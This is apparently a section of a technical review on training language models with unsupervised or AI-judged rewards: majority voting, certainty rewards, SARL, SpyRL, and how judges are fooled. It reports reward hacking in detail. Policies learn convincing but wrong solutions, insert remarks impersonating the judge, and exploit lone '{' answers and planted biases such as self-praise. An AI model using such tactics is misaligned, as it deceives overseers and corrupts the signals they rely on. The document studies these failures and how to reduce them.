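Several methods, including the one Fu and colleagues analyse, need no written verdict on an answer. They score how certain the policy is, how often its answers agree, how its reasoning is organised, or how well it does in a game for which a program already has the outcome. These scores measure something other than quality, so training on them helps only while higher scores correspond to better answers.

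### Certainty

Before it writes each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. When one token has almost all the probability, the model is certain how the text continues. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several rewards based on these probabilities. One is self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread:

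$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $U$ gives every token the same probability, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Another is negative entropy:

$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all tokens are equally likely and zero when one token has all the probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. If each has a probability of 50%, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy reward is −0.69. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, self-certainty rises to 0.51 and the entropy reward to −0.33.

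Both rewards assume that a model is more often right when it is more certain. This is plausible for a calculation, where uncertainty over the next digit may well signal a mistake. In advice, the probability of the next word also depends on how conventional the wording is, so a policy could raise either reward by writing platitudes.

### Majority vote

Agreement among several answers is a different sign of confidence. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use it to replace the answer key. The policy writes 64 answers to a question, and a program extracts the final result from each and finds the most common one. Writing $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ for the final result of answer $y$, the reward is

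$$r(x,y_i)=\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_j)=a]\Big]$$

An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common result and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the 64 answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, so named because the policy trains on the test questions without their correct answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. During training, its accuracy on MATH-500 closely tracked that of a policy trained with the real answer key. A model can also surpass the majority vote of its starting policy. On AMC problems, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority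 vote before training.

Most rewards can be correct even when the vote usually picks the wrong answer. At the start of the AIME run, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The policy's mistakes varied so much that most wrong answers differed from the one the vote picked and correctly received 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". But the 92% overstates how useful the signal is. Suppose 20 answers include three 12s, one correct 15 and sixteen other wrong results, all different. The vote picks 12, so 16 of the 20 rewards are right, but the update reinforces only the incorrect 12s.

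Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish and present answers properly, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, which suggests that it often failed to do this. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its answers to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The gain was 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

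Taking more samples makes the majority vote more stable but not more correct. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish sampling error from the bias that remains when the policy's most probable answer is wrong, and note that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds some outside supervision by checking answers with tools, so that a common wrong answer does not gain votes from round to round.

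### Why the favourite answer takes over

Without such a check, the majority result keeps gaining. Since the vote gives a reward of 1 or 0, the exact solution of the usual objective multiplies the probability of every answer that ends in the majority result by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority result, a fully converged update changes it to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

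Each such update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority result by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is sharpening again, but based on votes instead of probabilities. With $\beta=1$ the factor is about 2.7, so two updates raise a 60% majority to 80% and then 92%, whether the result is right or wrong.

The odds compound because each round starts from the latest policy. If the KL penalty stayed tied to the original model, the 60% majority would rise to 80% and stop there. But the penalties now common are too small for this to help much. At $\beta=0.001$, DeepSeek's setting for R1, a single converged update would make the majority answer almost certain.

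He and colleagues prove that under repeated updates $p$ approaches 1 and all other results disappear. Their theorem states two assumptions: the same result wins the vote in every round, and every update makes it more likely. The second assumption is too weak, since a probability can keep rising and still level off at 70%. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update goes at least a fixed fraction of the way to the fully converged update. The theorem also states that the remaining gap eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, but this holds only when every update converges fully.

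Both assumptions held in a check on four problems, with 1,024 samples at each step. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share grew from between 7% and 15% at the first step to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The researchers extend the analysis to the certainty rewards, which also concentrate probability on what the policy already favours.

### Early gains, then collapse

Sharpening helps when the policy's most likely answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. To measure the net effect, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the answer key. At first, training with majority votes matched or beat training with the key on three sets of competition problems. Later, agreement with the majority kept rising while accuracy fell, as the policy moved towards giving the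 same answer every time, which guarantees perfect agreement.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stabilising choices, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers progressively shorter, because that probability falls with every added token. Averaging over the tokens removes the advantage of brevity but rewards repetition, because a model that has begun to repeat a phrase assigns the next word a probability close to 1. The two entropy-based rewards average this way, and both produced repetitive text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

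The team also tested whether training corrects mistakes by training on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy-based reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

Collapse depended heavily on the number of training problems. Performance held up for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repeats. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 didn't cause collapse either, which may be why TTRL, with its small test sets, showed such steady gains.

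The researchers also trained the policy on only 32 problems, chosen because its majority answer to each was wrong at the start. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers matched the answer key, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved, so the policy cannot have improved by learning the correct answers to those problems. The researchers suggest that sharpening may have carried over to other problems where the policy's most common answer was right. But random rewards also improve some models, so the votes may have contributed little.

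Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. He and colleagues therefore propose a short voting run as a test of which model to train, using 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no answer key, but they date the collapse by the accuracy of the rewards, which they define by comparison with the key.

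### How collapse spreads between problems

The theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why 512 problems are more dangerous than 32. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces the difference to parameters that the problems share.

In a simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, A and B. The policy samples three answers at a time and the majority earns the reward. The log-odds $z_i$ of answer A to problem $i$ depend on one parameter of its own and on one that all the problems share, such as a general liking for short answers or for a particular number. On average, training changes the log-odds at the rate

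$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle,\qquad F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of A, $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all the problems. The first term sharpens each problem towards its own favourite. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term moves all the problems in the same direction and does not weaken.

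Suppose the model favours A with a probability of 60% on half the problems and favours B with 60% on the other half. The two halves push the shared parameter by 0.048 in opposite directions, so they cancel out. If chance then makes A two points more likely on every problem, the first half favours A at 62% and pushes with 0.057, while the second half favours B at only 58% and pushes with 0.039. The net push is towards A, which increases the shift further. This feedback continues until the favoured answers reach a probability of about 79%, after which a shift common to all problems dies away. With few problems, the model becomes confident on each one before the shift is large, but with many, the shift has time to flip the problems that favoured B, and every problem ends up with the same answer.

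In simulations with a weak shared parameter, the tipping point was about 540 problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% with fewer problems, but with more it fell to chance (50%) even though the reward was nearly perfect.

Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, which had to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Collapse became more common as the number of training problems grew. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, and restoring a strong one made nearly every run collapse. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes collapse, at least in this network. Forecasts based on the network before reinforcement learning were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer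 to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the account remains a promising hypothesis about the collapses that He and colleagues observed.

### Agreement in meaning

Voting needs a program that can detect when two answers are the same. Ten replies to the man who wonders about gymnastics will be ten different texts with one vote each, so the program would reward an arbitrary one. Even if it could match the replies, the most common advice may not be the best. A policy that usually gives mediocre advice and occasionally excellent advice would get no reward for the excellent advice.

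EMPO, a method from 2025, deals with the matching problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing. As He and colleagues describe it, an answer's reward is the share of the samples in its group:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

where $C(y)$ is the group that contains answer $y$, and $G$ is the number of samples. If five of eight replies recommend a beginners' class, two recommend seeing a doctor first and one advises against gymnastics, the rewards are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The average reward is highest when every reply makes the same recommendation, so training favours the policy's usual opinion and discourages alternatives.

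In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with EMPO to compare it with their own method. On mathematics, EMPO did nearly as well as training with an answer key. On WildBench, where a language model judges responses to difficult requests from real users, the score dropped slightly, from 29.9 to 29.2. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval rose from 24.0% to 27.6%. These are single runs by a competing team, but they fit the worry that a typical answer to an open-ended question may not be a good one.

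### The structure of the reasoning

SARL ignores the final answer and scores how the policy's reasoning is organised. The idea comes from studies in which models reasoned more accurately when their steps formed a "small-world" network, with tight local clusters and short paths between distant parts. Scoring a response takes four steps:

1. A program splits the reasoning into steps, and a separate model turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
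2. A clustering algorithm sorts the steps into types, which might correspond to planning, calculating and checking.
3. The program draws a network of the types and links any two that occur one after the other.
4. It computes the reward from the network.

The reward is

$$r=\tfrac12\,C+\frac{1}{1+L}$$

The clustering coefficient $C$ is the share of pairs among a type's neighbours that are linked, averaged over all types, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two types. If the policy plans, calculates, checks and then stops, the three types form a chain. Planning and checking have no direct link, so $C=0$, $L=4/3$ and the reward is 0.43. If the policy returns to planning after the check, the chain becomes a triangle, with $C=1$, $L=1$ and the maximum reward of 1. The reward is the same whether returning to planning fixes an error or adds nothing.

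The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, with separate training runs for mathematics and for open-ended requests. All the methods use GRPO except DPO.

| Training | Four mathematics tests | WildBench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64.5 | 29.9 | 24.0 |
| Answer key | 71.7 | – | – |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 71.1 | – | – |
| DPO on preference labels | – | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| EMPO | 71.5 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
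| SARL | 72.2 | 39.0 | 27.0 |

In mathematics, four very different rewards produced almost the same gain, so much of it may have a common cause, possibly shorter reasoning. On AIME 2025, the untrained model's responses averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192-token training limit, and all four methods shortened them. But the structure score also helps identify correct answers. When the researchers sampled 256 responses to each AIME 2025 problem from the untrained model and chose the one with the highest score, it was right for 50% of the problems, compared with 23% for a random choice.

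There is no such check for open-ended requests. SARL's large gain on WildBench came with shorter responses, so length does not explain it. But the gain was greatest in coding (from 14.7 to 29.9) and mathematics (from 16.4 to 26.8), and much smaller in information and advice (from 48.7 to 52.0). The WildBench gain also depended on the judge. It was 9.1 points with GPT-4o, 5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 with Claude Sonnet 5. On AlpacaEval, SARL did no better than EMPO. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could exploit the reward, and that their checks cannot establish whether the written reasoning is faithful. The evidence suggests that well-organised reasoning often accompanies good answers to hard, technical questions, but there is much less evidence about judgement or tact.

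### A game with a known outcome

Another approach takes a task with no checkable answer and adds a question that has one. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with SpyRL, which is based on the party game Who Is the Spy? Suppose the task is to summarise a government report. The model being trained plays four players who receive the full report. The fifth player, the spy, receives it with 20% of the text hidden. Each player writes a summary, reads the others' summaries and votes on who the spy is.

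A vote earns 1 if it names the spy and 0 otherwise, which a program can check because it assigned the roles. The summaries earn rewards according to the votes against them:

$$r_{\text{spy}}=-b\,(m_{\text{spy}}-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\frac{b}{4}\,(m_{\text{spy}}-\bar m)-c\,(m_j-\bar m)$$

Here $m_{\text{spy}}$ and $m_j$ are the votes against the spy and against ordinary player $j$, $\bar m$ is the average for the four ordinary players, and $b$ and $c$ are fixed weights. Suppose both weights are 1, and the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets two. The spy then receives a reward of −2.5, the wrongly suspected player receives −0.875, and the other three receive 1.125 each.

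Two details of the training were essential. The program subtracts each role's usual reward so that the policy is not penalised for the spy's handicap. In the mathematical version of the game, where players write and solve a problem based on a text, leaving out this correction lowered average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4% to 37.5%, whereas the full method raised it to 50.4%. Training also alternates between writing and voting. Training both at once lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 53.1%, but alternating between them raised it to 79.5%.

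On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o preferred the SpyRL-trained Qwen3-8B's summaries to the untrained model's in 75% of comparisons, and its stories in 77% to 78%. SpyRL also has a sizeable human evaluation, which most methods that do without human labels lack. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts, and placed the trained Qwen3-4B's story above the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. SpyRL's stories won 48% to 49% of GPT-4o's comparisons with stories from a model trained on GPT-4o's own rubric scores. Grading for the rubric training cost about $900, while SpyRL needed no outside grader.

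Wang and colleagues describe the reward as verifiable, but only the reward for voting is. The writers' reward depends on the voters' opinions, so SpyRL is a form of self-judging in which training on a question with a checkable answer helps the judge keep its skill. Under the printed instructions for stories, voters must also look for shallow content, weak narrative and lack of creativity, so each vote is partly a judgment of quality. The spy has no prompt at all in those instructions, but according to the paper's text, 20% of the prompt was hidden.

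To test whether texts with more votes against them were worse, the researchers had GPT-4o rank the five texts in 100 games for each of the two tasks. Texts with more votes against them did rank lower. But the comparison includes the spy, whose missing information could both attract votes and lower the quality of its text. A better test would compare only the four players with the full input, since a useful reward must also separate good from mediocre work among them.

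The game directly rewards text that does not look as if its writer lacked information. For a summary, this is close to rewarding completeness and accuracy. For a story, it could favour conformity, since an original treatment of the prompt may look like the work of someone who never saw it. The human rankings are evidence against this, because the students also preferred SpyRL's stories for novelty. Advice is harder to turn into such a game. The question about gymnastics is only a few sentences long, and a spy who didn't see the important sentence would probably answer a different question. The voters could then identify the spy without judging the quality of the other four replies.

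## How training finds a judge's mistakes

To see how training turns a judge's occasional mistakes into the policy's usual behaviour, researchers need to know which accepted answers are wrong. Most therefore study problems that have an answer key and hide the key from both the policy and the judge.

### Measuring the gap between verdict and truth

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about research at Google DeepMind, explain that they trained on mathematics for this reason, although their real interest is in "fuzzy" tasks such as writing and open-ended research. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.)

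Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy according to the hidden key. The judge's false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of right answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate $p$, the share of all answers it accepts, is then

$$p=a\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap between verdict and truth:

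$$p-a=(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}-a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. The judge then accepts 57 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 69% and the gap between pass rate and accuracy is 9 percentage points. If the policy still gets 60 answers right after training, but its wrong answers become convincing enough that the judge accepts 80% of them, the pass rate rises to 89% and the gap to 29 points.

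The gap can never exceed $1-a$, the share of wrong answers, so it is at most 5 points for a policy that is right 95% of the time. But a small gap doesn't prove that the judge is reliable, because the wrong answers it accepts can offset the right answers it rejects. If the judge in the example accepted 30% of the wrong answers and rejected 20% of the right ones, it would make 24 mistakes in 100 verdicts and the gap would be zero.

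### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this gap during self-rewarding. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To keep the policy's accuracy low, Zhou turned off its extended reasoning and made it answer in a compact data format.

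Before training, the policy answered 20.9% of the 1,319 test questions correctly. As a judge, it accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones. The formula gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, the pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap grew to 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.80 at that accuracy.

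A control experiment suggests that the judge was the cause. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key and kept the rest of the method the same, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. Self-rewarding also changes the judge's own weights, so Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were neatly organised solutions with faulty arithmetic. They had become shorter on average, so judges' familiar preference for longer answers does not explain the increase.

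These answers also fooled judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The figures come from the mildest of the three runs. Averaged over all three runs, the share that the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges unanimously accepted rose to 65%.

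Requiring several judges to agree helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half the wrong answers look polished and half look clumsy, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the polished ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong answers. Both would accept a quarter of them if their mistakes were unrelated, but here both accept 41%. Once training has made every wrong answer look polished, both accept 81%. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of the three judges as the training reward, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

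The size of the effect depended on how often the policy was wrong. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap reached only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy started at 89% and the gap stayed slightly negative. Low accuracy didn't always lead to hacking, though. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate diverged from accuracy in only three of five runs.

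Selection alone can produce the same gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. With a single program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

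### A judge that commits to its own answer

Zhou first told the judge to recompute the solution independently and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's. With this change, the same model accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could still see the policy's answer.

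An independent judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems as a judge, so its false-positive rate should have been at most about 7%. With the recomputing prompt, the rate was 71.9%, so the judge must have been following the solution it was shown instead of working independently.

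Zhou also used an independent judge as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if it exactly matched its own. Over three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy still didn't improve much, so a reward that resists hacking doesn't by itself teach the policy to solve more problems.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding task, this cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It widened the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because the smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong. The main experiment was unusually favourable to the method, since the same 4-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time as a judge and 21% of the time as a policy, presumably because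 Zhou suppressed reasoning only in the policy.

It also works only if a program can check whether two answers match. If a judge writes its own advice to the man considering gymnastics and then reads the policy's, the two can differ without either being wrong. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead of an answer, but leaves this to future work. The central experiments also used small models and school mathematics, so the 1.2% figure can't be used to predict results on open-ended questions.

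### Which mistakes spread to new questions

A judge's mistake does more damage if the policy applies it to questions outside its training set. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". They earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

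A grader's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. In one test, an artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. Once a policy had trained against this grader, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised the ones that were rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, the same as chance.

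A judge's mistakes about one kind of question spread to other questions of that kind. To teach caution, Yue and Vance made one judge accept only answers it considered more than 98% likely to be right. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the capitals of 12 former states, such as the Roman Republic, and the judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model was asked about capitals of former states that had not come up in training, and it refused to name 98% of those it had previously known. It had not lost the knowledge, since it named 94% of them correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

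To confirm the cause, they took a grader that accepted as many answers as the key did and changed only its verdicts on those 12 questions. The model refused 5% of questions about unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges made the same mistakes. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss. Many studies of reward hacking overlook such false negatives, where a judge rejects a correct answer.

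Changes in the form of answers also carry over to new questions. A grader that favoured long answers made the policy write longer answers to such questions in all eight runs. This may explain why Zhou's gap appeared on test questions that the policy had not trained on, since the policy could have learned a generally convincing way to present a solution. If these findings extend from short factual questions to advice, a judge that slightly underrates blunt replies about health, for example, would probably do more harm than one that makes scattered errors, because the policy can recognise health questions and stop giving blunt replies to them entirely.

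### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

As policies improve, developers may have to rely on judges weaker than the models they train. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

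The reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. This tactic appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words, hacking set in faster.

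The researchers propose debate as a remedy. The policy also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues that it is wrong before the judge decides. The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. But the critic also tried to hack the judge by using capital letters and claiming catastrophic flaws. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer.

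Weakening the judge both reduces its skill and widens the policy's lead over it, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by pairing judges and policies of different sizes. If the lead is what matters, pairs in which the policy has a similar lead should behave alike. If the judge's skill matters instead, a good judge should resist hacking by any policy.

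Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using eight judges in 12 judge–policy pairs. The judges saw no reference and gave only the probability of a "Yes" verdict, without reasoning. To allow for their different starting points, Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy had used up:

$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

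Here $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training. If a judge at first accepts 20% of wrong answers and later accepts 60%, then $h=0.4/0.8=0.5$.

One planned comparison clearly contradicted the idea that a judge's lead over the policy determines how easily it is fooled. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. Yet $h$ reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the first pair and 90 with the second, and later levelled off at 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. A second planned comparison pointed the same way. Over all 12 pairs, judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, and the data were consistent with no correlation.

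A typical accepted answer concerned three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

The policy's average accuracy on new questions rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairs. To test whether the judges had limited the gains, Wang also trained both policies with the answer key. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges probably had limited its improvement. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so its flat accuracy may be due to the training recipe rather than the judges.

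The dispute is still open. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. An attempt to predict how badly three further judges would do was also inconclusive. Most importantly, only one judge was smaller than its policy. That judge solved the problems about as well as the policy and came from another model family, so the study barely tests the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model more gives some support to the skill explanation. Both explanations favour choosing a stronger judge, but they differ on whether the same judge will become easier to fool as the policy improves, which matters for long training runs.

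A judge's size doesn't reliably predict its skill. Among Wang's judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, $h$ levelled off at 0.37 for the Qwen model, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

### Predicting the first flaw

Even a skilled judge can have a few serious flaws, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They reasoned that an update can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They call the product of these two rates the flaw's exposure:

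$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per update, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain the flaw, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per update, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per update. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns only 1.2, so the first should take hold sooner even though the judge resists it better.

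Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known flaws, such as answering with a lone "{", writing only "Thought process:" or simply asserting that the answer is correct. Some of their judges accepted such answers even when comparing them with a reference solution. On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of these flaws in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. The researchers therefore planted the flaws in advance by fine-tuning the policy on a mixture of its own correct answers and small amounts of each flaw.

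A flaw became established in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw to become established was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly identified the first flaw in 6 of these runs, and the policy's rate of producing each flaw did so in 2. The researchers also recorded predictions before training for six further runs, each with only two planted flaws, and all six were right. The predictions cover only the first flaw. Once that flaw appears in most of the answers, another that the judge accepts even more often can replace it.

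In two runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that had taken over, but another took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. On a hard problem, a lone "{" may be the only answer in its group that the judge accepts, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Each accepted flaw therefore pushed the model about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

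A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit, which complicates the case for choosing a judge by its general skill. A judge trained to verify mathematics was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But the trained judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and policies exploited the trained judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. Wang's judges had no such training, and Wang limits the conclusion about skill to judges without it.

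### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Lyu and colleagues planted flaws in the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* plants them in the judge instead, and its tasks are closer to open-ended work. Its test environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to score an answer against a rubric and a second to look for a single feature that has nothing to do with the rubric. The training reward is

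$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 would get 1.1 if it also had the feature. Because the program records both parts, the researchers can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus instead of improving its answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on tasks that require following detailed instructions. The four planted preferences were for particular words, phrases of blessing, a set format and self-praise. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight combinations of task and preference, and never appeared in the other two.

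The researchers trace the difference to how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if good answers have the feature more often than poor ones. If 40% of good answers and 25% of poor ones have it, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, so the ratio is 2.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
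| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. This fits Lyu and colleagues' account, because training on the clean score also leads the policy to produce features of good answers more often, and so to collect more bonuses. But six runs are too few to establish this explanation, and the planted features may have differed in how common they were at the start.

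The damage appeared mainly on the tasks the policy had trained on. Clean training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard, which also uses a model judge, did not reliably show such damage. The policy trained on instruction following with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model, even though its score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge has some of the same preferences.

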